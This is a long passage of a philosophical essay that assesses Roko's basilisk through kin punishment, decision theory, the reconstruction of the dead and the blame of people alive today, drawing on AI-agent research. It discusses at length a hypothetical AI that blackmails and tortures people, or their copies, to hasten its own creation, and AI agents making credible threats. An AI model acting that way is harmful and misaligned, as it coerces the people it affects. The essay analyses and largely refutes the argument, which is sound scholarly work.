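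Some findings fit the hostage explanation less well. The effect of a punitive demolition faded after about a month, and demolitions in one district did not reduce attacks from neighbouring districts, although the army applied the policy everywhere. Someone weighing the risk to his family would respond to the policy itself, wherever the latest demolition had been. Benmelech and colleagues suggest that attackers may be short-sighted. They also mention a theory that people who walk past the ruins every day feel humiliated and become passive, in which case fear for a hostage would not explain the effect.

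Arrests could be another explanation, since soldiers who demolish a house may also break up the group that sent the bomber. The researchers had no data on where arrests took place. To reduce the problem, they left out cases in which the army had demolished a house in direct retaliation for a suicide attack within the previous month, because other military measures were most common then. The estimate hardly changed, which makes arrests a less likely explanation but does not rule them out.

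Families may also have stopped some attacks themselves. Udi Shani, an Israeli general who headed a committee that opposed the demolitions, told The New Republic that most of the military and security professionals had wanted to continue them because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. The committee's reasons for opposing the policy included moral concerns and public relations, and it did not study deterrence scientifically. If informing explains much of the effect, the study is weaker evidence about relatives who can do nothing to prevent an attack.

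Other research has produced mixed results. A 1991 report by Aryeh Shalev on the first intifada found that violence did not fall after demolitions and sometimes rose, but it relied on only seven two-month observations. *When Deterrence Backfires* (2023), which Klor later wrote with Michael Freedman, is more serious counterevidence. It links house demolitions to Palestinian radicalisation and Israeli deaths, so the effect of demolitions may vary between periods. Indiscriminate violence does not always backfire, however. Benmelech and colleagues cite Jason Lyall's finding that insurgents in Chechnya attacked less after the Russian army used it.

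The 2015 study is reasonable evidence that threatening families can deter some attacks for a short time, but it does not show that Israel was wise to do so. The researchers warn that demolitions might increase other kinds of attack, and conclude that politics matters far more than military measures in starting or ending a terror campaign.

### Threatening a reconstructed ancestor

In Roko's argument, the AI threatens a donor with her own suffering or that of her reconstruction. It could instead threaten to reconstruct her great-great-grandmother and torture her unless the donor pays. The great-great-grandmother may have died in 1890 without ever hearing of a computer, but the threat would be no weaker, because it is meant to influence the donor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a similar possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI threatens to mistreat conscious simulations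 to blackmail people outside the simulation.

In Stross's comparison, Hitler's great-great-grandmother would suffer for her own act, whereas a hostage suffers for what someone else does. Using Göschl as a hostage would mean telling Hitler in 1933 that her reconstruction would suffer if he started a war. The threat might have restrained him if he had believed it and cared about her, but torturing her after his death could not influence him.

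Threatening a great-great-grandmother would also put little pressure on a donor. Most people cannot name any of theirs and would worry far more about their children. It is also doubtful that anyone could reconstruct a woman who left only a few dates in a parish register. The AI would have to invent nearly all of her memories and character, so the donor could reasonably regard the result as a stranger.

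But threatening a stranger might be enough if the donor cares about everyone's suffering, as many of Roko's readers tried to. An AI could threaten to torture a million simulated strangers. Even if the donor gave each stranger only a thousandth of the weight she gave her mother, together they would matter as much to her as a thousand mothers.

Such threats may also turn people against whoever makes them. The commenter who told Roko that torture would bring a mob to the institute's gates made the same point as critics of the demolitions. A donor who learns that an AI would torture her family might give her money to people trying to stop it from being built.

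An AI that already existed could use hostages, as the emperors did, to make people obey it from then on. But hostages would not help the AI hasten its own creation, because donors would still have to predict the threat.

### Moral objections and the meaning of "punishment"

The most familiar moral objection is that a punisher who does this uses the relative merely as a means, which Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that people must never do to anyone. All deterrence uses the offender to some extent, since the state makes him an example to others, but he usually has the fair chance to avoid punishment that Hart required. A hostage lacks that chance because her safety depends on someone else's decision.

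If an offender's brother knew about the plot and kept quiet, the state can punish him for that without also punishing a baby in the family. A defender of kin punishment might reply that families act together, sharing in one another's successes and hiding one another's secrets. This may be true of the brother, but a great-great-grandmother who died before the offender was born cannot have helped or hidden him.

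A utilitarian, like Roko's AI, might still harm the hostage if that saved enough lives. In "On Punishment" (1954), the British philosopher Anthony Quinton tried to defend utilitarians against the charge that they would punish the innocent. He argued that the word "punishment" applies only to suffering inflicted on the guilty. Someone can hurt an innocent person, or punish her in the mistaken belief that she is guilty, but cannot knowingly punish her for something she did not do. On this view, an emperor who beheaded a rebel's daughter did not punish her.

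John Rawls, an American political philosopher, invented another word for the practice, "telishment". In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), he imagined an institution that allows officials to frame an innocent person whenever they think this would benefit society, for example by stopping a crime wave. Rawls argued that a utilitarian should ask what would happen if a society set up such an institution, and not only whether framing one person would do good. Officials could abuse their power, and people could not tell whether a convicted person was guilty or how likely they themselves were to be framed. He thought a utilitarian would therefore probably reject telishment.

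Unlike telishment, kin punishment does not depend on deceiving the public. Framing an innocent person deters criminals only if they think he was guilty, but a threat to relatives works best when everyone knows about it, and the Tang code specified which relatives would be punished. Rawls's worry about insecurity still applies, since a person who obeys every law may lose her freedom because of her brother's crime. But to show that kin punishment does more harm than good, a utilitarian would have to weigh this insecurity against the rebellions or attacks that the punishment prevents.

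In "Prolegomenon to the Principles of Punishment" (1959), Hart objected to settling such questions by definition, which he called a "definitional stop". He agreed that the standard case of punishment involves an offender, but he counted the collective punishment of people for what others did as a non-standard case. Even if we refuse to call it punishment, we still have to explain why a state should not do it.

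The claim that no rational agent would punish someone who could not have prevented the offence depends on how punishment is defined. On Quinton's definition, the claim is trivially true because nobody can knowingly punish such a person, but it does not tell us whether an AI would torture her. On a broader definition, the claim is false as it stands. An agent that cares only about results may have a reason to hurt her if the threat could influence someone else who knows of it, cares about her and still has a choice. If there is nobody to influence, hurting her achieves nothing in this way.

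## A future agent deciding whether to punish its predecessors

An emperor who killed a rebel's family could hope to frighten the next rebel. Roko's AI wants to have come into existence sooner, which punishment seems unable to achieve. Whether it could still have a reason to punish the people who did not help depends on how a rational agent should compare its options, which decision theorists disagree about.

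### When the past is fixed

Under causal decision theory, the most popular view among academic decision theorists, an agent rates each act by what it would cause. She multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability that the act would lead to it, then adds up the results. Whatever she cannot affect stays the same for every act she compares.

Suppose Roko's AI comes into existence in 2060 and considers whether to punish a woman who kept her money in 2010. Punishing her would gain the AI nothing, because it will have arrived in 2060 either way. It would also use computing power and make her suffer, which a benevolent AI would try to avoid. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

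The AI might still punish her to frighten people alive in 2061, but that could only win it obedience from then on. It might also punish her if it valued revenge for its own sake, but the AI Roko described values human welfare.

A causal agent would often like to bind itself in advance. To deter burglars who would read it, a shopkeeper might sign a contract to spend £10,000 hunting down anyone who steals £100 from him. After a theft, the hunt would not be worth the money. The contract works only if he signs it before the burglar decides, and the AI cannot commit itself to anything before it exists.

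The AI also could not solve the problem by changing how it makes decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, note that an agent that uses causal decision theory and can rewrite itself would abandon the theory for future dilemmas but keep it for any already under way. An AI that rewrote itself as soon as it began running might frighten people who had not yet made their choices, but it still would not punish the donors of 2010.

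### Choosing a policy that others may predict

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares proposed a different rule, called functional decision theory. An agent following it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. It counts the effects of that output wherever someone runs the procedure or an accurate model of it, including in the mind of someone who predicted the agent's behavior years ago.

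Their main illustration is Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The opaque box contains the million only if a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time expected her to take that box alone. A causal agent takes both, because the predictor has already either put the million in or left the box empty, and taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. Causal agents average $11,000, while functional agents, who take only the opaque box, average $990,000.

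Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, doing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they must show the same answer. The functional agent therefore refuses to imagine her choice changing while an accurate prediction of it stays the same, though she doesn't believe that any signal travels back in time.

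A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit is closer to the basilisk, because the agent has to pay after getting what she wanted. She is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A causal agent would see nothing to gain by paying once she was in the city. She knows this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver probably leaves her there. A functional agent pays, because she got the lift by being someone who would pay.

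Roko's AI in 2061 is like the hitchhiker after reaching the city. It already exists, the donors have already helped or not, and only the unpleasant part of the plan, the punishments, remains. If the donors could predict the AI's policy as well as the driver could read the hitchhiker's face, and if the prediction made enough of them help, a functional agent could carry out the punishments for the same reason the hitchhiker pays. Roko relied on an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that works in a similar way. In both blackmail cases that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the functional agent is the victim, but nothing in their theory prevents a blackmailer from using it too.

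*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay for readers who find the subject absurd, suggests thinking of functional decision theory as a promise, made as early as possible, always to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. According to the essay, people can safely make this promise now because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for the delay to matter. But the delay would matter a great deal to Roko's AI, because the donors had to predict it before it could promise anything. If functional decision theory is only a promise, then the AI has no earlier promise to keep.

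### What the threat would be worth

Suppose punishing one person costs the AI 1 unit, including any reconstruction and the suffering itself, and one person's help is worth 500 units. The AI considers a policy of punishing everyone in a group who does not help. If each member would help with probability *q*₀ without the threat and *q*₁ with it, the average gain per person is

500 × (*q*₁ − *q*₀) − (1 − *q*₁).

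The part before the minus sign is the value of the extra help. The rest is the cost of punishing those who still refuse.

| Person | Helps without the threat | Helps with the threat | Value of extra help | Cost of punishing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Informed, frightened into helping | 2% | 3% | 5 | 0.97 | 4.03 |
| Informed, unmoved | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
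| Informed, provoked into resisting | 2% | 1% | −5 | 0.99 | −5.99 |

Göschl could not have helped to build an AI in 1807, whatever anyone threatened to do to her. Even if her help were worth five billion units, the AI's expected gain from threatening her would be zero, because the threat had no chance of getting that help. Functional and causal agents agree about her, since no change in the AI's policy would have changed what she did. Punishing her could be worth something only if the threat influenced somebody else, as threats to a rebel's relatives did.

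Threatening informed people can benefit the AI even if very few of them respond. Of a thousand people in the second row, twenty would help anyway and the threat wins over ten more, leaving 970 to punish. The AI would break even with only about two extra helpers. But the policy fails if the threat instead turns ten of the usual twenty helpers against the AI, because it loses their help and still has 990 people to punish.

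These percentages are invented. In his post, Roko mentioned one person at the institute who had terrible nightmares about the idea. That suggests the threat could frighten someone, but not that it could raise money.

### What a donor would have to know

Yudkowsky had further objections that apply even if the AI uses a decision theory like his. In 2014 he wrote on Reddit that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to become a target of such blackmail even if they tried. In the LessWrong wiki's example, Alice has read Bob's source code, whereas a donor in 2010 had at most read a blog post about a program that nobody had written.

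Suppose two women donate money out of fear of a future AI. The first has somehow worked out the AI's design in detail and sees that it will punish her if she doesn't donate. If the design had been gentler, she would have seen that too and kept her money. The second reads Roko's post and panics, and she would have panicked just as much if the eventual AI were going to be harmless. Only the first woman donates because of the AI's actual policy, so only her donation gives a functional agent any reason to punish people.

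One could reply that a prediction does not have to be so detailed. The driver in the desert can predict what the hitchhiker will do without reading his source code. Someone who cannot predict a chess program's exact moves still knows that it won't give away its queen for nothing. Perhaps a donor could similarly know that a superintelligence would use any threat that worked.

But the chess player knows what the program is for. The donor would also need to know how the AI connects its choices with earlier predictions of them, and decision theorists disagree about that connection. Even great intelligence may not lead an AI to one answer. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, sees no inherent reason why an advanced AI should use one coherent decision theory everywhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk, writing about bargaining between powerful AIs in *CLR's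 Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, adds that attitudes to decision theory do not correct themselves. Future AIs' views on it may therefore depend on what earlier AIs and people happened to think. If so, a donor in 2010 would have had to predict decades of engineering choices. This makes Yudkowsky's objection very strong against Roko's original story, though it would be weaker if people one day built an AI whose design outsiders could inspect.

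### Fear without punishment

Yudkowsky also argued that a blackmailing AI would much rather have people believe in the threat than use any resources to carry it out. Suppose, in the example, that the fright caused by Roko's post is enough by itself to raise help from 2 to 3 per cent. An AI that punishes nobody then gains 5 units per person, while one that punishes gains 4.03.

Let *d* be the share of that rise that would disappear if the AI's real policy were to spare everyone. Sparing everyone is then worth 5 × (1 − *d*), and punishing is better only if 5 × *d* is greater than 0.97, which means that more than about a fifth of the rise must come from people who can tell a real threat from a bluff. If all the frightened donors are like the woman on the train, *d* is zero.

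A defender of Roko could answer that 500 units is far too low a value for one person's help, since by his estimate a year's delay means about 55 million deaths. If that help were worth five million units, punishing would be worthwhile once *d* passed about one in fifty thousand, and it is hard to rule out even that weak a connection between people's fears and the truth. This is a serious reply, but a connection so weak could just as easily work against the AI. A donor who vaguely senses what is coming may send money, or she may decide, as Roko did, that nobody should build such an AI. Raising the stakes multiplies the loss from her resistance as much as the gain from her help.

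Another reply, suggested by recent work on AI agents, is that an AI could prove its threats are real. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments, which would help AI agents cooperate, may also make their threats credible. Its example is ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk imagine AIs that deploy subordinate agents bound to instructions that others can check.

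These methods require both parties to exist at the same time, and an AI in 2060 cannot show a guarantee to a donor in 2010. The AI's builders could provide the guarantee instead, by publishing a design that includes the punishment and cannot be altered. The threat would then come from living programmers, and the donors could protest, go to court, or pay a rival team. The builders would also have to ensure that the punishment survived every redesign between the seed AI and the system with the power to punish, even though each new system might judge it a waste of resources.

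### Ignoring the threat

In a 2010 comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky proposed that people dealing with distant agents should accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore all blackmail. If a punisher can foresee that its target will not respond, it gains nothing by threatening her, as in the third row of the table.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of this policy with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish the secret unless the victim pays $1,000, and she runs it only if she predicts that he will pay. An agent who follows causal decision theory pays once the program is running, so the blackmailer runs it. An agent who follows functional decision theory refuses even after receiving a letter demanding payment, so she almost never sends him one.

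The functional agent does better by refusing, however, only if the blackmailer rarely makes mistakes. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs him $900 on average, less than the $1,000 he would otherwise pay. If she is wrong more than 0.1 per cent of the time, he does better by paying. The worse the threatened harm, the rarer such mistakes must be for refusing to be the better policy. If the basilisk's torture were a million times as bad for a donor as giving up her money, she would do better by refusing only if the AI tortured fewer than one in a million of the people who refused. Functional decision theory therefore does not by itself guarantee that the donor should ignore the threat. She would also have to consider AIs that might punish her for *giving*, and she knows no more about those than about the basilisk.

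The punisher can also be stubborn. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents who care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when these are likely to work and give in to credible threats from others. Each therefore wants to commit first. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done. The demands are incompatible, and conflict follows. An AI could instead promise to back down if it met an equally stubborn opponent, but it might fear that others would exploit this by demanding more. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* notes that agents who choose their policies in advance may also choose ones that clash if they start from different beliefs.

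Refusing to be blackmailed therefore doesn't ensure that nobody will try, since a punisher may have committed itself first or may expect the target to give in. But the order of events in Roko's story favours the donor, because her refusal is already on record by 2060. If no threat would have changed it, a functional agent has as little to gain by punishing her as by punishing Göschl.

She would be safest if the AI could tell that she was such a person. If it could not, it might punish everyone who refused, because two extra helpers in a thousand would make the punishments worthwhile. An AI able to reconstruct minds could presumably tell, and could spare her. It might then worry that others would copy her to be spared, which resembles Hart's point about fake excuses. But people in 2010 could have copied her for that reason only if they had foreseen the exemption, and they knew no more about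 the AI's exemptions than about its threats.

Ignoring threats works only against someone who punishes in order to be obeyed. A bank repossesses a house to recover its money, and a borrower who ignores its letters will lose the house. Similarly, an AI that punished people because it thought they deserved it would not be deterred by their defiance. Roko's AI, however, punishes only to get people to help it.

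Ignoring a threat can also go badly if the other side carries it out anyway. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested a way to limit the damage. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a man's business unless he leaves the market. The man gives his AI agent a "surrogate goal" by instructing it to care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the man is unharmed.

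The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly surrogate one, and tested whether language models responded to both in the same way. Telling a model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. The first was further training on examples, which the researchers did with GPT-3.5, an old model by 2026. The second used separate prompts to have the model detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the ordinary one, and answer the translation without seeing the original. The second method also interfered least with the model's other behaviour.

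The experiment tested how models respond to written threats, not whether a real opponent would switch to the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues say the opponent must be able to trust that the agent has the surrogate goal. A frightened donor could not use this method, because she would have to make herself dread wasted electricity in 2061 as much as her own torture, and the AI would have to know that she had.

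### Schwarz's procreation case

Roko's argument only works if the AI uses functional decision theory or something close to it. If the theory is mistaken, a well-designed AI might not use it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory and refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he thinks the theory is mistaken.

Schwarz begins with a man who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and who is certain that nobody will ever blackmail him again. Under functional decision theory, the man should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, since the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admits that he can't prove this to anyone who disagrees.

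In the procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have a child and is certain that this would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If functional decision theory recommended staying childless, his father would probably have stayed childless, and the man would probably not exist. By this reasoning, he should have the child.

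Suppose, with invented numbers, that his life is worth 100 without the child and 70 with it, and that there is a 90 per cent chance that his father decided as he does. A functional agent values having the child at 0.9 × 70 = 63 and staying childless at only 0.1 × 100 = 10, because if he stayed childless he would probably never have been born. A causal agent takes his own birth as given and compares 100 with 70, so he stays childless and has the better life.

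A reader objected in the comments that the case is impossible if the match between father and son is perfect. The father must have had the same reason to have a child, as must his own father, and so on back through the generations. But there must have been a first ancestor whose existence did not depend on this reasoning. He would have stayed childless, so nobody after him would exist. Schwarz replied that he had meant the match to be likely, not certain, which makes the case possible. He saw no sense, even a statistical one, in which functional agents do better in this case.

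A defender could say that functional agents do better because more of them get to be born. But the man deciding whether to have a child gains nothing from that, since he was born whatever he decides.

Roko's AI resembles the man in this story. It already exists, it can accept a loss or avoid it, and it would accept the loss only because it treats the history of its creation as depending on what it does now. Anyone who thinks the man should stay childless has the same reason to think the AI should leave the donors alone. The AI has less reason than the man to accept the loss, because the man's father used the same decision theory as his son, whereas the donors were ordinary people guessing about a machine.

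The theory also has an unsolved technical problem. A functional agent has to work out what the world would be like if its decision procedure gave a different output, which is like asking what would follow if a sum had a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, and Schwarz doubts that anyone has a good model of it. To evaluate its threat, the AI would have to work out how donors in 2010 would have behaved if its decision procedure had given a different output.

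None of this makes a punishing AI impossible, because people can build machines that follow bad theories. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with functional decision theory, but he would prefer to build a causal agent and adjust what it cares about. An agent with enough pride, for example, would refuse blackmail because it would rather be ruined than submit. Builders could likewise produce an AI that punishes donors under causal decision theory by giving it a desire for revenge. The danger would then come from the AI's values, which would have nothing to do with anyone's predictions of it.

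### Copying the dead

If a donor dies before the AI exists, the AI can punish only a reconstruction of her. A copy good enough to count as her would need her memories, her character and her capacity to suffer. Neuroscientists think that memories and habits depend largely on the connections between nerve cells, and an adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion of them. The AI would have to know most of the pattern of these connections and run it on a machine that could have experiences, though some philosophers think no computer can have them.

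Brains decay quickly after death, so the AI would usually have to work from whatever else the person left behind. Someone who donated in 2010 might leave twenty years of emails, photographs and bank statements. The AI could probably use these to imitate how she wrote and guess much of her character, but it would have to make up whatever she never recorded. If she had arranged for a company to freeze her brain, the AI might have far more to work with.

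Göschl left only a few entries in parish registers, which leave even the year of her birth uncertain. At eight bits per letter, an entry of two hundred letters takes up 1,600 bits, while storing a single bit for each connection in her brain would take a hundred trillion. Her descendants carry some of her DNA, and if either Hiedler brother was Alois's father, Hitler inherited on average about three-sixteenths of his from her. But even her complete genome would not be enough to reconstruct her memories, since identical twins have practically the same genome and different memories.

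A very powerful AI might try to create every woman who fits the records. With just forty unknown facts about Göschl, each with two equally possible answers, more than a trillion different women would fit, and the AI could not tell which one was her. Punishing them all to be sure of including her would raise the cost in the worked example from 1 unit to more than a trillion. The AI also could not reliably trace the present state of the world back to 1807. Much of the evidence has turned into heat, and nothing can catch up with the light that left the Earth that year, which is now more than two hundred light years away.

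Even a perfect copy of a person might not be that person. Some philosophers hold that a human being is a living animal. On this view, Göschl's life ended in 1854, and nothing that happens to a copy can hurt her. Others think continuity of memory and character is what matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined a machine that records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and builds an exact replica on Mars. He argued that being replicated this way is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone who agrees has reason to fear what an AI might do to their own replica.

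Parfit thought a donor should care about what happens to her replicas, though he did not conclude that a replica must be the same person as the donor. Suppose the AI makes two perfect copies of her, tortures one and sends the other on holiday. They cannot both be her, because they are two people and she was one, and neither has a better claim than the other. Her caring about them is enough for the threat to work, whether or not she is right to care.

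The dispute makes no difference for Göschl, because a copy built from a few dates would not be her on either view. The AI would be torturing a new woman for a birth that took place more than two hundred and fifty years before she existed.

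## People alive now

Göschl had an excellent excuse because she knew nothing of Hitler and no threat could have influenced her. Not everyone alive in late 2026 has that excuse with a future AI. Take a nurse who has never heard of the basilisk argument, a student who has just read about it, a retired engineer who donates to AI safety research, and a researcher at an AI company. They differ in how much they contribute to the AI's arrival, what they could have done about it, and what they know.

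### The nurse

The nurse has a small causal role. Companies train AI systems on text from the internet, so a forum post she wrote in 2014 about treating blisters may have gone into one of them. The neighbour who kept Göschl's husband talking at market would have had a similar role in Hitler's birth.

A person alive now has more control than Göschl did, because she could sell her car tomorrow and send the money to a research institute. Her only defence is therefore ignorance.

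Roko exempted people who had never heard of existential risks, and in 2010 that was nearly everyone. The exemption covers fewer people now. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The nurse may have heard about this on the radio. If so, she would be a potential target under a literal reading of Roko's rule, although nobody has told her about the threat. But an AI that followed the purpose of the rule would spare her, as it would spare Göschl, because the threat could not have influenced her.

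The nurse has no duty to find out about the threat. Rosen's walker had no duty to check the boundaries at the municipal office before setting out, and the nurse has even less reason to search an old internet forum for threats from machines that don't exist.

### The student

Yesterday the student was in the nurse's position, but today she read an article, which by Roko's reasoning has made her a target. Roko's warning creates the danger it describes, whereas most warnings, such as a thin-ice sign, help people avoid a danger that already exists.

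Christian theologians faced a similar difficulty with people who had never heard of Christ. Catholic teaching excuses ignorance that a person could not have overcome with reasonable effort, and calls it "invincible". Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that people who had heard nothing of the faith were not guilty of unbelief, though God might condemn them for other sins. In 1964 the Second Vatican Council taught that people who do not know the gospel through no fault of their own can be saved, but that someone who knows the Church to be necessary and refuses to enter it cannot be. A person who hears a missionary and rejects the message may therefore end up worse off than if the missionary had never come.

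Annie Dillard tells a joke about this in *Pilgrim at Tinker Creek* (1974). An Inuit hunter asks a priest whether he would have gone to hell if he had never known about God and sin. The priest says no. The hunter then asks why the priest told him.

The priest could answer that knowing God is good in itself, and that the sacraments will help the hunter live well and be saved. Roko could not say anything like this to the student. In his story the ignorant have a life of "fun and plenty", so even if she gives away all her spare money, the best she can hope for is the life she would have had if she had not read the article. Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines what the thought experiment owes to older religious arguments. The thought experiment seems to keep the punishment but leave out most of what made the religious message worth spreading.

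If telling people exposed them to torture, the friend who sent the student the link would be easier to blame than she is. He would have put her in danger directly, even though he knew what the article claimed and could have kept quiet. Roko's AI would have no reason to punish him for sending it, since spreading the threat helps the AI.

The student also may not have learned much. Suppose she finds an anonymous note under her door, warning that a future mayor will fine everyone whose door is not green. She now knows that somebody has made this claim, but the note gives her no reason to think any mayor will do it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* argues that a person who has read about the basilisk is, for practical purposes, as ignorant of future AIs' motives as before.

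The article supports this by listing the conditions the threat depends on. The AI must come to exist, be able to copy her closely, adopt an unusual decision theory, have no better use for its computers, and so on. If there were ten such conditions, each independent and with a 50% chance of being true, all ten would hold about one time in a thousand. That chance would still be alarming if the punishment were terrible enough. Roko himself, regretting that he had ever come across these ideas, wrote of probabilities of about one in 500.

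Alice could not plead ignorance when she put a powder in Bob's coffee that was as likely to be cyanide as sugar. But she knew what cyanide does and how to avoid the risk, whereas the student doesn't know what the AI would want or whether doing as Roko's AI asks would make her safer.

### How many people have worried

*2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016) gives some idea of how often the argument frightens people who know it. The organisers surveyed readers of LessWrong and related blogs between 24 March and 1 May 2016, and 3,083 people took part. About half of them answered a question on whether they had ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk:

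| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Never anxious about it | 79.4% | 1,275 |
| Anxious, but only as a person who worries about everything | 11.8% | 189 |
| Anxious, without that qualification | 8.8% | 142 |

The respondents chose to take part, so the shares may not hold for LessWrong's readers in general, and they are not evidence about the wider public. The question also covered even a moment's unease. When the organisers asked respondents for the longest time they had spent worrying, about 94 per cent of those who answered had never worried for more than an hour, while five people said they had worried for more than a year.

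The survey is also the closest thing to evidence on whether the threat raises money. People who had worried about the basilisk were about twice as likely as others to have given to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of the institute that Roko's readers supported. The organisers doubted that the basilisk was the reason, since anyone who could worry about it probably worries about AI in general. The most common gift among the worried was ten dollars, far less than all their disposable income. Bensinger notes in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* that writers who described the argument as a way of raising money never cited anyone who had used it for that.

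### How close the researcher is

The researcher knows far more than the student and works on the technology itself. But if Stross is right that software will design everything after the seed AI, she is still only a remote cause of any AI that could punish people.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company graded its research on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 4, a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at this level in 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of that research and development, Claude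 did at least large parts of the work under close human direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked at level 5.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that relying on AI to assess AI's work is risky. Human supervision can also be limited. According to Mint, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. Each week, an automatic system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further checks, and about fifty reached a person.

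Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but the newest outside evidence suggests something close to a doubling. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed staff from August to October for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI.

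Taken at face value, these estimates mean that without the added help from AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace instead of twice. But they are hard to check, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic's own estimate, in a document about one of its recent models, had been 1.7 times. METR's was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

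METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the recent past. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

People still take part in AI research, though AI does a large and growing share of the work, so Stross's picture of a researcher who writes a seed and then leaves is wrong for now. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI's assistance, not through AI working alone. Roman Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classed such mixed teams as "indirect" self-improvement, in contrast to a system that makes all the changes itself. A researcher who stays at a company for five years may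 work on every model it produces in that time. To be as close to Hitler as that researcher is to the latest model, Göschl would have had to be present at the births of Johanna, Klara and Adolf too, and have some say in how each child turned out.

The picture may become accurate later. METR saw no strong evidence of an obstacle that would halt progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in this. If AI systems begin designing their successors without human help, the researchers of the 2020s will be at the far end of a chain like the one Stross described.

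Even then, being far back in the chain would not reduce their effect on when the AI arrives. If a seed AI is a day late and every later step takes just as long as it would have anyway, the twentieth system is a day late too. Distance matters more for what the twentieth system is like, because people at the start of the chain cannot choose how the later steps are carried out.

Some early delays do not delay the final result. If a company's new data centre will not open until March, it makes no difference whether a programmer finishes her part in January or February. This excuses people whose work was not holding anything up, wherever they are in the chain.

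### What one person's share is worth

The retired engineer might say that his donation is too small to matter. On Roko's premises, this is a poor excuse.

Suppose that 10,000 equally useful people would build the AI in ten years, and that the time needed is inversely proportional to the number of people. The job then takes 100,000 person-years of work. If one person stays away, the other 9,999 need about 10.001 years, so the AI arrives 0.365 days late, or a little under nine hours. At Roko's figure of 150,000 deaths a day, about 55,000 people die in that time. If the engineer pays one contributor's salary for one month of the ten years, his share is 1/120 of those deaths, or about 460.

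These figures follow from Roko's premises and a simple rule for dividing up the work. Real projects do not follow that rule, so the figures are not estimates of what anyone's work or money would achieve. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that Claude produces code faster than people at Anthropic can review it. One more programmer who only wrote code might add nothing there, while one more good reviewer might add a great deal.

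The figures do show that a small fraction of an enormous total can be large. Derek Parfit made a more general argument against ignoring small shares in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined 10,000 wounded men lying thirsty in a desert and 10,000 people who each have a pint of water. They can pour it into a cart that will be driven to the men, who will share the water equally. Each pint gives every man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to notice. But if all the givers kept their water for that reason, the men would get nothing. Parfit concluded that an effect can matter morally even if it is too small for anyone to perceive, and that people should also consider the effects of what they do together.

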